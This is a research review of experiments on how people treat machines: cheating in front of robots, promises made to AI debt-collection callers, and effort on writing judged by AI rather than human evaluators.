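People may have condemned the theft because the money belonged to someone other than the robot. Many said that others would cheat robots because robots cannot notice it or have no feelings, which suggests that they did not see the robot as the victim.

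In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015) measured both cheating and guilt. Sixty people judged which half of a square contained more dots. In some rounds they earned 10 cents for choosing one side and 1 cent for the other, whether or not they were right. They worked alone, with a person in the room, or with a robotic head that glanced around on the same schedule as the person. Neither the person nor the robot could see the participant's screen.

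Hoffman and colleagues measured cheating by how much more often people made errors that earned them money than errors that cost them money. The gap was 29 percentage points for people alone and 20 for those with a human or a robot. The evidence for this difference is weak, because it was only just significant after the researchers combined the human and robot groups and used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Afterwards, people who had been with the robot reported less guilt than those who had been with the human (1.5 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.05). If both results hold up, a robot can make people cheat less without making them feel that they owe it honesty.

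Later experiments suggest that a robot's effect depends on whether people think it can do anything about cheating. Petisca's doctoral thesis describes several, mostly using a dice game that was easy to cheat at. In the first, 72 people played alone, next to a silent robot that stared at them, or next to a robot that stared and also read out instructions. There was significant cheating among people who played alone and among those with the talking robot, but not among those with the silent one. Perhaps the talking robot's scripted speech made its limits obvious. But the three groups did not differ significantly from one another. In a second experiment, people playing online cheated as much with a looped video of the robot on their screens as without it.

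In a third study, with 123 people, one robot responded to suspiciously high scores with remarks such as "That is an unusual amount of luck." Cheating declined over the game in that group, but the groups' overall averages did not differ significantly. Petisca also describes a 2016 field study in which people took more snacks from a table in a public space when a robot was watching it than when a human was, and suggests this was because they could see others taking snacks without consequences.

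### Following a robot's instructions

If people thought a machine was entitled to hold them to account, they might also obey it. Hoffman and colleagues asked participants how strongly they had felt the presence of an authority. On a seven-point scale, the average was 2.7 with the robot and 2.5 with the human, so participants felt little authority from either. They said they respected the robot less than the human (4.6 against 5.5), but the difference was not significant.

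Petisca's thesis reviews experiments in which robots gave people instructions. Goetz and Kiesler (2002) found that people exercised for longer with a serious robot than with a playful one. In a later experiment by Goetz and colleagues, people who tasted jellybeans and made up recipes complied more with the playful robot. Winkle and colleagues (2019) found that a robot exercise instructor got people to do more when it expressed goodwill toward them.

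People follow robots' instructions, and how far they comply depends partly on the robot's manner. But these experiments compared robots with other robots, so they do not show whether people would obey a human more readily. A stronger test would have a robot and a person give the same tedious order, and then conflicting orders. Even then, someone who followed the robot's order might be obeying the researcher who had put it there.

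### Social scripts without obligation

Both sets of findings could be correct, because people may follow social scripts with a machine without believing that they owe it anything. Rating a computer tutor generously takes a few seconds and has no downside, so people have little reason to consider whether the tutor deserves it. In the coin-toss experiment, people could gain money by lying and take as long as they wanted to decide. Someone who stops to think is more likely to remember that a machine will not be hurt or think less of them. The review of virtual reality studies by Felnhofer and colleagues fits this explanation, since beliefs about who controlled a character affected how people felt about it more clearly than how they behaved toward it. By the same logic, a borrower could politely promise an AI caller to pay and then feel free not to, and a writer could answer an AI evaluator courteously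 with pasted text.

This account is weakest in its evidence for politeness, which comes from small experiments. One of them did not replicate, and there may be little politeness to explain. Fogg and Nass's result poses a different problem for the account. Their subjects did 44 extra seconds of dull work for a computer that had helped them, which is a small effort but more than a reflex.

Repeating the coin-toss experiment with a modern conversational AI would be a better test. Participants would need to believe that the AI could not detect lies and that no human would see their individual reports. The account would be wrong if people cheated as rarely with the AI as they do with a person on the phone and expected to feel just as guilty about lying to it. It would also be wrong if people failed to follow even low-effort social routines with the AI, as Heyselaar's participants failed to do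 with a desktop computer.

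## Promises made to AI debt collectors

Debt collectors ask people to pay, and often to promise that they will. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers on more than a million late payments at one large Chinese lender, and found that the AI callers collected less. Choi, Huang and colleagues suggest that promises to an AI feel less binding, much as people seem to feel freer to lie to a machine for money. The evidence that the AI callers collected less is strong, but the evidence about why is much weaker.

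### The lender and its callers

The lender makes small, unsecured loans online, mostly to people under 30 and mostly at 24% interest a year. It starts calling on the second day after a missed payment. After 90 days it reports the borrower to credit agencies, whether a human or an AI has been calling, so borrowers faced much the same formal consequences either way.

The cases date from 2021 and 2022, before lenders could use today's conversational AI. The AI callers had an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each reply into one of seven categories, and answered from a script. They asked borrowers to pay within two hours, or at least by the end of the day, and warned of late fees and damaged credit records. When one borrower said a typhoon had left many people stranded, the AI replied that the loan's funder was pressing for payment and again asked for it within two hours. Human callers also had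 templates but could depart from them, and part of their pay depended on how much they collected.

### How much the AI callers collected

The first comparison relies on a company rule. AI callers kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining, while humans took over larger debts by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan should be almost identical to those who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at 300 yuan probably comes from the difference in callers. Borrowers did not know about the rule, and their age, sex, education and credit scores did not change abruptly at the threshold. Repayment also did not jump at 200 or 400 yuan, where the rule did not apply.

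The second comparison is a randomized experiment with 147,424 larger debts. Humans handled half of them throughout. AI callers handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and humans took over on day 6.

The table shows how much less the company collected when it used AI callers, in percentage points of the overdue amount. Choi and colleagues discounted later payments slightly because the lender could have lent the money out again in the meantime.

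| Days past due | Small debts, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI until day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

With small debts, human callers' lead over the AI peaked at about 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. The lead narrowed partly because human callers collected little after the first month, while the AI kept calling almost twice a day. With larger debts, most of the gap disappeared within days after humans took over.

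The randomized experiment is a better guide to what human callers add than the comparison of debts just above and just below the 300-yuan threshold. Only about 20% of debts just above the threshold had a human caller on day 2, yet the gap in repayment was already 3.8 percentage points. Human callers alone could explain that gap only if they collected 19 points more than the AI, over twice the difference in the experiment. The company also called borrowers just above the threshold two to four times as often as those just below it in the first 25 days, which may account for some of the gap.

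Human callers also put more pressure on borrowers through other people. Borrowers list two "emergency contacts" when they sign up, usually parents or colleagues, and from day 6 humans called these contacts much more often than the AI did. A borrower whose contact learns about the debt becomes accountable to that person too. These calls do not explain the early gap. From April 2022 the company banned them before day 5, and the AI still collected 9.4 points less than humans through day 4, compared with 13.3 points less before the ban.

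On small debts, the AI's long-run shortfall was about 2 points for borrowers with high credit scores and considerably larger for those with low scores. People who can easily pay may just need a reminder, which a machine can give, while those who would have to go without something else or borrow from a relative probably need persuading.

### Whether a promise binds

Economists have two main explanations for why people keep promises they would gain by breaking. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) proposed that people feel guilty about letting down someone who is counting on them. The other explanation is that people dislike breaking their own word. Vanberg (2008) tested the two against each other by switching some subjects' partners after they had exchanged promises, without telling the partners. Subjects treated a partner they had made a promise to better than a new partner who had received the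 same promise from someone else, although both partners expected equally good treatment. This suggests that people care about keeping their word, and not only about what others expect of them.

The two explanations have different implications for AI. An AI caller cannot feel let down, so if people keep promises out of guilt, a promise to an AI should bind them only to the extent that they think of the lender behind it. If people simply dislike breaking their word, it may not matter much who they gave it to. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (Laudenbach, Pirschel and Siegel, 2018) cites experiments in which people kept promises less often when dealing with institutions or machines, even machines with a recorded human voice. These results fit the guilt explanation better.

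Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on day 2 of the randomized experiment:

| Caller | Promised to pay | Paid that day after promising | Paid that day without promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Human | 65% | 54% | 28% |

Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human caller, and their promises to the AI were less strongly associated with repayment. After adjusting for the month and hour of the call, borrowers who promised an AI that they would pay were 13 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who spoke to an AI and made no promise. The difference was 25 points for human callers. About a third of the borrowers who promised an AI that they would pay that day did so.

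Borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who promised may have been planning to pay anyway. The figures for promises to a machine (13) and to a person (25) could therefore differ even if promising had no effect on whether borrowers paid.

Suppose 40 out of every 100 borrowers will pay today and 60 won't, regardless of what they say on the phone. A human caller presses for a clear answer and gets promises from 35 of the 40 who will pay and 15 of the 60 who won't. Then 70% of those who promised pay, compared with 10% of the rest, a difference of 60 points. Borrowers answer the AI more carelessly, and it gets promises from 25 of those who will pay and 25 of those who won't. Then 50% of those who promised pay, compared with 30% of the rest, a difference of 20 points. The difference is larger for the human caller, even though no one felt bound by a promise, because borrowers were more candid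 with the human about what they were going to do.

Something like this could easily have happened. In the transcripts, borrowers often answered the AI with "uh-huh" or "okay, okay, okay, okay," perhaps only because they wanted to get off the phone.

The AI and human callers also recorded promises differently. The AI counted only promises to pay that day, while humans also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, which are easier to get. This could explain part of the 21-point gap in promises. It can't explain why people who promised a human paid on the same day more often than people who promised the AI, since some of them had only promised to pay by the next day, which would lower their same-day rate.

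The AI also made mistakes in recording promises. A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found a promise in only 84. In another 100 in which the AI had recorded none, the assistant found a promise in five. Such mistakes put some people in the wrong group, which obscures the difference between those who promised and those who did not. If the mistakes were unrelated to who paid, correcting them would raise the AI's 13-point difference to about 17 points, still well short of 25.

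When callers checked on a promise the same day, humans also typically did so sooner, after about an hour and a half, compared with more than three and a half hours for the AI. In the first 15 minutes after the call, a promise was associated with about the same increase in payment for both kinds of caller (3 points). The human advantage appeared only over the following hours, perhaps because borrowers felt a lasting obligation to the human, or because the human soon called back.

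Two other results suggest that promises may have less effect than they seem to. When the company replaced the fourth version of its AI caller with the fifth, the share of borrowers promising to pay fell by about 11 percentage points, but the amount collected by day 5 hardly changed. The new software may have been stricter about what it counted as a promise. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports an experiment at six pawnshop branches in Mexico City, in which some borrowers were randomly assigned to promise to repay, with no financial penalty for breaking the promise. These promises were ineffective. Pawnshop customers already have a strong reason to repay, because they lose their gold if they don't, and they made the promise when they took out the loan rather than when they were late. But the experiment assigned promises at random, which the Chinese lender's did not, so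 it is a more direct test of whether promises work.

A lender could settle the question by randomizing whether its human and AI callers ask for a promise. If asking raised repayment more when the caller was human, self-selection could not explain the difference.

### Other reasons the AI callers did worse

Differences in calling may explain part of the AI's 8.8-point shortfall on day 2, whether or not promises have any force. The AI made 4.75 calls per borrower that day, compared with 6.12 for humans. The company assigns borrowers at random to human callers, some of whom phone more often than others, so Choi and colleagues could estimate how much this mattered. The number of calls made no consistent difference, but borrowers whose callers left shorter gaps between calls paid slightly more. The AI waited about 13 minutes longer between calls than a typical human did, which would account for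 about 1.7 of the 8.8 points. Its slower follow-up after promises might account for another 1.4, though that estimate is not statistically significant.

The AI's conversations were also shorter, averaging 28 seconds compared with 47 for human callers. Borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on either within ten seconds, so the difference wasn't due to people hanging up as soon as they recognized the AI. Calls between 9:00 and 9:30 a.m., when the company phones everyone assigned to a human, are a better test of whether conversation length explains the AI's worse results. In the first calls of that period, borrowers answered the AI and the humans about equally often, and the AI's conversations were about 8 seconds longer. The AI's promise rate was still 22 percentage points lower, and the share of borrowers who paid that day was 16.5 points lower. Short conversations are unlikely to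 be the main reason for the gap.

Poor understanding of speech is a more plausible reason, and the company upgraded its software five times, mainly to help the AI understand callers better. Between the first and fourth versions, the share of calls that failed because of silence, voicemail or replies the AI could not interpret fell by about 13 points. The amount collected by day 5 rose by 3 points, which closed about a quarter of the gap with humans. Later versions did not clearly increase it further.

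But handling a conversation takes more than recognizing words. When someone answered a borrower's phone and said the borrower was in jail for drunk driving, the AI recommended using the company's app. When a borrower asked to negotiate, it said it could not wait any longer. A human who responded like that would probably collect less too. Because the human callers were more flexible than the AI, the experiment can't show how much borrowers cared that the caller was a machine.

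Laudenbach and colleagues give some reason to think that the human side of a call matters. They studied a large German bank that sent every late borrower a letter and then had an employee phone them. The employee gave no new information, made no threats and could not change the loan's terms. The bank randomly assigned some borrowers to a first call on a Saturday, when people are easiest to reach, and others to a first call on a Monday, when they are hardest. This let the researchers estimate the effect of speaking to someone.

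Speaking to an employee raised the chance of paying on time by 34 percentage points among borrowers whose chance of being reached depended on the day, and by perhaps half that among borrowers in general. Those who spoke to an employee were also less likely to fall behind again. The calls do not seem to have worked mainly as reminders, because borrowers who sounded surprised to hear about the debt were no more likely to pay than others. Borrowers paid more often when the employee had a more likeable voice. In an experiment by Karlan, Morten and Zinman (2015), text reminders improved repayment only if they included the name of a loan officer the borrower knew.

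This evidence doesn't rule out that an AI could do the same, because the German study compared a human call with no call, and a synthetic voice can also be likeable.

### Later payments

Four days of AI calls seem to have had a small but lasting effect on repayment. A year later, borrowers in the AI group had still repaid 0.7 percentage points less of the original late payment, although humans had been pursuing it since day 6. They were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment (62.7% compared with 60.4%) and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

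Choi and colleagues think contact with an AI may alienate borrowers from the company in a way that a weak human caller does not. They looked at borrowers whose first human call was less effective than usual. Those first called on a weekend had paid 1.5 points less by the end of that day, and those assigned to less experienced callers had paid 1.1 points less, but both gaps closed within days.

These checks offer limited reassurance, because the human callers were only slightly worse than their colleagues. The AI's gap peaked at 12.1 points and was still 0.7 points after a year, or about 6% of the peak. If the gap for weekend calls shrank to the same proportion of its peak, it would be 0.1 points, which is too small for this data to detect. Borrowers assigned to callers with no more than a month in the job had repaid 0.6 points less after a year than those assigned to experienced callers.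 That difference is not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the AI's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a human as ineffective as the AI might do the same lasting damage.

Borrowers in the AI group may have missed payments because they had learned that being late meant a few days of calls they could easily ignore. The company kept borrowers in the same group, so those who fell behind again usually got AI calls again. Missing payments would then be a rational response to a weaker collector, which is a simpler explanation than resentment at having been called by a machine.

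### Feeling judged

*AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which 3,514 people in eleven European countries imagined phoning a collection agency about an unpaid €89.99 bill for headphones. They read a script of the call, in which they agreed with either a human or an AI to pay in installments. Clajus and Stricker work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection firm that may have an interest in showing that customers accept AI.

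Participants felt judged or uncomfortable more often with the human than with the AI (19% versus 11%, as estimated by the researchers' model). They also rated the human as slightly fairer and more empathetic, and the AI as slightly more efficient. They were equally willing to pay after either call.

If AI callers make people feel less judged, that could be kinder to people in debt, but it could also lead them to pay less. However, the human and AI scripts also differed in content. The human told the customer that it would have been better to get in touch earlier, while the AI thanked the customer for being honest. Participants also read that they had waited ten minutes for the human and ten seconds for the AI. They may have felt more judged by the human because of the reproach, rather than because the speaker was human.

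The equal willingness to pay is consistent with the Chinese results, because the bill was imaginary and participants didn't have to pay it. In the Chinese experiment, many people told the AI they would pay and then did not.

### Newer AI callers

Today's AI callers can handle conversations that the Chinese lender's could not. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment with 70,000 job applicants. Those randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by human recruiters. This result may not carry over to debt collection, because many borrowers want the call to end, whereas applicants want the interview to go well.

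No published trial seems to have randomly assigned late borrowers to language-model or human callers and measured what they repaid. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tests whether language models can negotiate with debtors of various personalities, and *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) tests whether they follow legally required procedures in Thai calls. Companies publish totals without a comparison group. The South African firm Nutun said its AI collector made more than 1.8 million calls in a month and brought in almost 7 million rand (Cline, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, 2026). That is about 4 rand per call, but there is no way to know what human callers would have collected from the same people.

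Experiments on charitable giving are the closest substitute, since they also ask people to give up money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI and professional canvassers used text chat to try to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people took part in an experiment on how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or with another person made no difference to what they gave.

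The first result shows that an AI can be better than skilled humans at getting people to give up money, so the Chinese AI callers' failure was probably due in large part to their limited abilities. It is weak evidence about obligation, because donors gave the money on the spot. A borrower who agrees to pay tonight has to follow through hours after the call, when the caller's arguments may have become less persuasive and feeling bound by a promise would matter more.

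A sales experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), which Choi and colleagues cite, comes closer to isolating the effect of what people believe about the caller. AI callers that offered customers an attractive loan renewal without disclosing that they were AI did as well as proficient human salespeople. When they disclosed it at the start of the call, their success rate fell by 80%, and customers rated them as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The experiment measured loan sales rather than whether people kept promises, but it shows that believing a caller is a machine can greatly change how people respond, even when the machine is competent.

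Choi and colleagues point out that people may soon be unable to tell whether a caller is human, and may start to assume that every caller is an AI. If borrowers pay human callers more because they believe they are talking to a person, human collectors could then lose their advantage even if AI callers don't improve.

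## Writing judged by an AI instead of a person

The Chinese lender's AI callers were clumsier than its human callers, so the results don't separate how borrowers felt about owing something to a machine from how well the machine handled the calls. Experiments on written work can avoid this problem by varying only who people think will judge them, because people finish writing before the judge does anything.

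Two experiments published in 2026 compared writing judged by an AI with writing judged by a person. In one, some volunteers writing for a charity spent less time on it when the judge was an AI. In the other, paid workers describing pictures wrote more for the AI but also pasted in more text from elsewhere.

### Fundraising messages

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,280 Americans for a ten-minute online study that paid $2. They asked the participants whether they would spend a few minutes helping a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages and wrote a message asking people to donate to a food bank. The researchers told some that a group of people would evaluate their message and others that an AI algorithm would.

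Some volunteers in each group also received performance pay. They earned 1 cent for every point their message scored out of 100, and $10 if it was among the 20 best, which were meant for use in a real campaign.

The researchers measured effort mainly by writing time, which they recorded without telling the volunteers. Unpaid volunteers with a human judge wrote for an average of 294 seconds. Pay added about 42 seconds when the judge was human and 26 when it was an AI. Volunteers judged by an AI wrote for 23 fewer seconds if they were paid and 7 fewer if they were unpaid, but neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level.

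The effect was clearer among people who cared less about the cause. Before the task, volunteers rated how much priority the government should give to food shortages, and the researchers had planned in advance to compare those above and below the median. The table shows how AI evaluation changed writing time relative to human evaluation, adjusted for demographics.

| | Less committed | More committed |
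|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | −36 seconds | +22 seconds |
| Paid | −40 seconds | −10 seconds |

These are drops of 12% to 14% among the less committed. Neither figure for the more committed is distinguishable from zero. Unpaid volunteers who were less committed also wrote slightly worse messages for the AI, which a separate group of human raters scored about 3.5 points lower out of 100. Paid volunteers' messages were no worse.

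Abel and colleagues report that the effect of AI evaluation differed significantly with volunteers' commitment, whether or not the volunteers were paid. This holds for unpaid volunteers, but the figure the paper uses for paid volunteers compares those judged by an AI with unpaid volunteers judged by humans. Comparing paid volunteers with each other gives a 30-second gap between the less and more committed, which chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.24, inferred from the published p-values).

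The experiment also tested whether people would work harder for an AI that judged more like a human. Half of the unpaid volunteers with an AI judge learned that it would consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their message was. This made them about 20 percentage points more likely to think that emotional language and anecdotes would score well. But they did not rate the AI as any fairer or better at identifying effective messages. They also wrote for 16 seconds less than volunteers with the ordinary AI judge, though that difference could be due to chance. Unpaid volunteers with the ordinary AI judge wrote for about as long, on average, as those with a human judge.

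About a week later, the researchers told volunteers whether their message had scored above or below their group's median, and invited them to write a campaign slogan for no extra money. Among those who had been unpaid, people who got bad news from the AI spent about 13 seconds, or a fifth, less on the slogan than people who got bad news from human judges, though this result is borderline (p ≈ 0.10). People who got good news from the AI showed no such drop. Good news improved volunteers' opinion of both kinds of judge, but they still considered the AI less fair and less effective.

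Abel and colleagues conclude that volunteers wrote less for the AI mainly because they doubted its judgment. Volunteers rated the human judges' ability to identify effective messages at 7.9 out of 10, and the AI's about 1.1 points lower. Among less committed volunteers, each extra point was associated with about 10 more seconds of writing. Controlling for these ratings reduced the estimated effect of AI evaluation from 41 seconds to 31.

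Doubt about the AI's judgment therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the drop. Abel and colleagues call it the primary mechanism because it accounts for more than perceived fairness or transparency does, but they acknowledge that most of the effect remains unexplained. The true share could be higher, because a single rating measures doubt only roughly, or lower, because people who were never going to try hard may also have thought poorly of the AI's judgment.

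### Image captions

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an experiment on ordinary paid writing. In November 2024, 208 online workers in the United States each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers told about half of them that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Both judges scored the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. Workers received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image.

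Awarding bonuses to a fixed share of captions rules out the judge's perceived leniency as an explanation for any difference between the groups. If every caption scoring at least 7 out of 9 had earned a bonus, workers who thought ChatGPT was generous could have put in less effort, and workers who thought it was harsh might have given up. When captions compete for a fixed number of bonuses, a generous judge raises everyone's score without changing the ranking, so leniency doesn't affect a worker's chance of a bonus. That chance can still depend on the judge's accuracy and tastes, and on how hard the other workers are trying.

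ChatGPT and a team of three graduate students both later scored every caption, which cost less than $12 for ChatGPT and $6,480 for the students.

| Average per caption | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from graduate students (0 to 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Score from ChatGPT (0 to 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |

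Workers judged by an AI wrote longer captions in less time than workers judged by a person, and pasted text into about twice as many captions. The pasting accounts for the time saved. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as those with it, and the two groups spent about the same time per caption once Almog and colleagues took pasting into account. Workers who wrote their own captions do not seem to have rushed because the judge was an AI.

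The increase in pasting is less certain than it looks. Almog and colleagues report very small p-values, but they appear to have calculated them as if each of the roughly 4,000 captions were independent. About three-quarters of all the pasting came from 26 workers who pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. The 9.7-point difference between the groups is equivalent to about ten extra people pasting into every caption.

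Almog and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the pasted text came from AI. When they asked directly, 13 workers admitted using a tool like ChatGPT. When they offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag one of their captions as AI-written, 29 predicted that it would. By this measure too, workers used AI more when an AI was judging them.

The graduate students gave slightly higher quality scores to the captions written for the AI, by 0.10 points, apparently because they scored pasted text higher. But they also scored longer captions higher, by about 1 point per 100 characters, and the AI group's extra 22 characters were worth about 0.22 points. At equal length, the captions written for the AI scored about 0.12 points lower. ChatGPT scored the human-judged group higher, both before and after controlling for length.

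Controlling for length is questionable here because the choice of judge affected length. Suppose a thorough worker writes a 240-character caption for a human judge and scores 6, while a hasty worker writes a 220-character caption and scores 5. With an AI judge, each writes 20 more characters and gets the same score. The thorough worker's caption for the human and the hasty worker's caption for the AI are then both 240 characters long. Comparing those two would suggest that the AI judge lowered quality by one point, even though neither worker's score changed.

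A company receives the captions at their actual length, and at that length human graders liked the AI group's captions at least as much as the other group's. Only ChatGPT's scores therefore support the finding that an AI judge lowers the overall quality of the work.

### Guessing what the judge rewards

Workers may have written longer captions for ChatGPT because they thought it would reward length. People with a human judge may also have avoided pasting because they thought a person would disapprove of AI-written text. In either case, they would have been trying to please the judge, much as Tetlock's subjects shifted their opinions toward those of a partner whose politics they knew.

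*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with more than 13,000 participants, on how people present themselves to AI assessors. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them. In one study, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they imagined a human assessor and 5.85 when they imagined an AI. Imagining an AI assessor therefore raised the average rating more than twice as much as imagining a human one.

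The likely reason is that people think AI values analytical traits. Goergen and colleagues tested this by asking some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Those participants then presented themselves about as analytically as people facing a human assessor. About 200 people dropped out of that group, many at the extra writing task, compared with fewer than 30 in each of the other groups. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to think about the question, which makes the result less certain.

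Goergen and colleagues also told some applicants to a research pool that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision. These applicants' self-descriptions fell between those of applicants assessed only by an AI and those of applicants assessed only by a human.

People who want a job or money that an AI judge controls can respond strongly to it, even if they don't otherwise care how it rates them. This kind of accountability affects what people emphasize more than it affects how hard they work. In an exploratory analysis, Goergen and colleagues found that people said they would put in less effort for an AI assessor than for a human one.

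Programmers may also adapt to an AI reviewer. In 2025 GitHub, a site where people submit changes to shared software projects, introduced an AI that comments on submissions before a human decides whether to accept them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that in projects that adopted it, people submitted more changes at first but fewer later, and the changes became smaller. Automated accounts submitted more. This looks a little like workers pasting text for ChatGPT to judge. But the AI joined the human reviewers instead of replacing them, so the study provides little evidence about working for an AI alone.

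### Rules fixed in advance

Some reactions to automated judges may come from the rule being set in advance rather than from the judge being a machine. A manager can decide whether work deserves a bonus after seeing it, while a simple automated system needs a rule before the work begins. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, tested the effect of setting the rule early while keeping a human in charge of it.

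Strobel paired 254 online "workers" with 254 "managers." Each worker had 120 points, worth $1.20, and chose how many to give up. The manager received two points for each one the worker gave. The manager also set a threshold, and workers who gave at least that much received a 120-point bonus, which cost the manager nothing. In one version the manager set the threshold after seeing what the worker gave, and in the other the manager set it beforehand. Workers chose an amount for each version. The instructions never mentioned an algorithm.

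Workers gave less when the manager set the threshold beforehand than when the decision came later. When managers chose between the two, workers gave an average of 50 points under the advance rule and 63 under the later decision. When a random draw chose, they gave 52 and 60. About 84% of workers considered the later decision fair and 81% the advance rule, so a sense of unfairness probably does not explain why they gave less.

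Strobel suggests that workers' expectations explain the difference. Workers expected the threshold to be 10 to 12 points lower when the manager set it beforehand, although managers set similar thresholds in both versions. But workers stated these expectations after choosing how much to give, so they may have been justifying their choice. Workers may also have been more generous when the manager would see their choice before deciding, for the same reasons that people behave better in front of an audience.

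In either case, people gave less under a human-made rule that involved no machine. If people assume that an AI judge applies a rigid rule, they may hold back for the same reason. A language model can respond to unexpected strengths in a piece of writing, but the writer may not expect it to.

### A noisy judge or a less important opinion

People might put less effort into work for an AI for two main reasons. They may doubt that it can tell good work from bad, in which case effort is less likely to be rewarded. If that is the reason, they would cut back just as much for a human they considered equally unreliable. Alternatively, they may care less about a machine's approval, even if they trust its accuracy.

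How much a judge's random errors should matter depends on how scores turn into rewards. In the caption experiment, workers competed for a $1 bonus. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve and taking care lifts a worker's caption from average to one standard deviation above average. If the judge's errors are half as large as the real differences in quality, taking care raises the chance of a bonus from 12% to 80%, an expected gain of 68 cents. If the errors are twice as large as the differences, it raises the chance from 28% to 47%, an expected gain of 19 cents.

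Noise matters less when pay simply rises with the score. If a judge randomly adds or subtracts points, a message that is one point better still scores one point higher on average. Effort pays less only if the judge is also less responsive to quality, for example if a one-point improvement raises the score by only half a point. Most of the volunteers in the fundraising experiment who received performance pay could expect to earn it this way, at 1 cent per point, although the $10 prize was a contest.

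People don't necessarily work less when the measure of their performance is unreliable. Sloof and van Praag (2010), in *The effect of noise in a performance measure on work motivation*, paid people for their performance plus a random amount. Participants worked significantly harder when the random part was large than when it was small. In an earlier experiment by Sloof, noise made no difference to effort.

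Abel and colleagues' results give some support to the noisy-judge explanation. Of their three measures of what volunteers thought of the judge, only its perceived ability to identify good messages predicted effort after controlling for the other two. The "human criteria" instructions left people's doubts about the AI intact, so their failure does not count against the explanation.

Other results from the same experiment fit the explanation poorly. If less committed volunteers held back because an AI would reward their effort less, the drop should have been considerably larger when their pay depended on its score. It was almost the same, at 40 seconds with pay and 36 seconds without. Unpaid volunteers also had a reason to care about the judge's accuracy, since a good message could help the food bank only if the judge picked it. But this reason should have mattered most to people committed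 to the cause, who doubted the AI about as much as the others did and still did not clearly reduce their effort.

Attitudes toward technology also suggest that doubt about the AI judge was not the main reason people wrote for less time. Volunteers who thought technology was good for society had more confidence in the AI judge than skeptics did. If doubt were the main cause, the skeptics should have cut back more. Yet among unpaid volunteers, the optimists spent about 32 seconds less writing under AI evaluation, while the skeptics spent 16 seconds more. The evidence is only suggestive, because optimists and skeptics differ in other ways and the researchers compared several subgroups.

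The approval explanation has less direct evidence. Almog and colleagues asked workers how happy they would feel about a high score from their judge, leaving the money aside. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT (p = 0.006). But more people in the ChatGPT group had pasted their captions, which may partly explain the difference, since people who pasted had less reason to be proud of a high score.

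The effect of commitment in the fundraising experiment also fits the approval explanation. People who care about food shortages have a reason to write well whoever the judge is, but those who care less may be writing mostly to make a good impression, and may see little point in impressing a machine. Overall, these results fit the approval explanation somewhat better than the noisy-judge one, but mostly because the noisy-judge explanation doesn't account for them well.

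People may also be reacting to the organization's decision to use AI. Abel and colleagues asked the people who rated the messages how they would feel about donating to a charity that used AI to pick effective ones. About 30% said they would be less likely to donate, most often because using AI seemed inauthentic. Volunteers might similarly think a charity that won't read their message doesn't value it. Smith (2026) reports a study by Nikolova, Milanova and Wang in which participants put 13% less effort into writing slogans when the example slogans had an AI label, even though the label didn't indicate who would judge the work.

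### An experiment that could decide

An experiment to separate the two explanations would need to vary the judge's accuracy independently of whether the judge is human. Researchers could start with pairs of old fundraising messages whose proceeds they know. They could then find two human judges and two AI judges, with one of each kind picking the message that raised more money 60% of the time and the other 85%. Each volunteer would be told one judge's true record and then write for that judge. All four judges would use the same published criteria, so volunteers would have less reason to suspect that an AI applies different standards.

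If the noisy-judge explanation is right, people will spend more time writing when the judge is more accurate, and the same amount of time for a human and an AI with the same record. If approval matters, they will spend more time writing for the human even when the records match. Both explanations could be true. The researchers would also need to check that volunteers believed the records, for example by paying them to predict how much higher each judge would score a careful message than a careless one.

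A further test would remove the rewards for effort. New volunteers would learn that a lottery will decide who gets a bonus, and that the judge will read their message, send back an opinion and delete it without anyone using it. Since effort cannot affect the bonus, a noisy judge gives people no financial reason to hold back. If people still spend longer writing for a human, they likely care more about a human's opinion.

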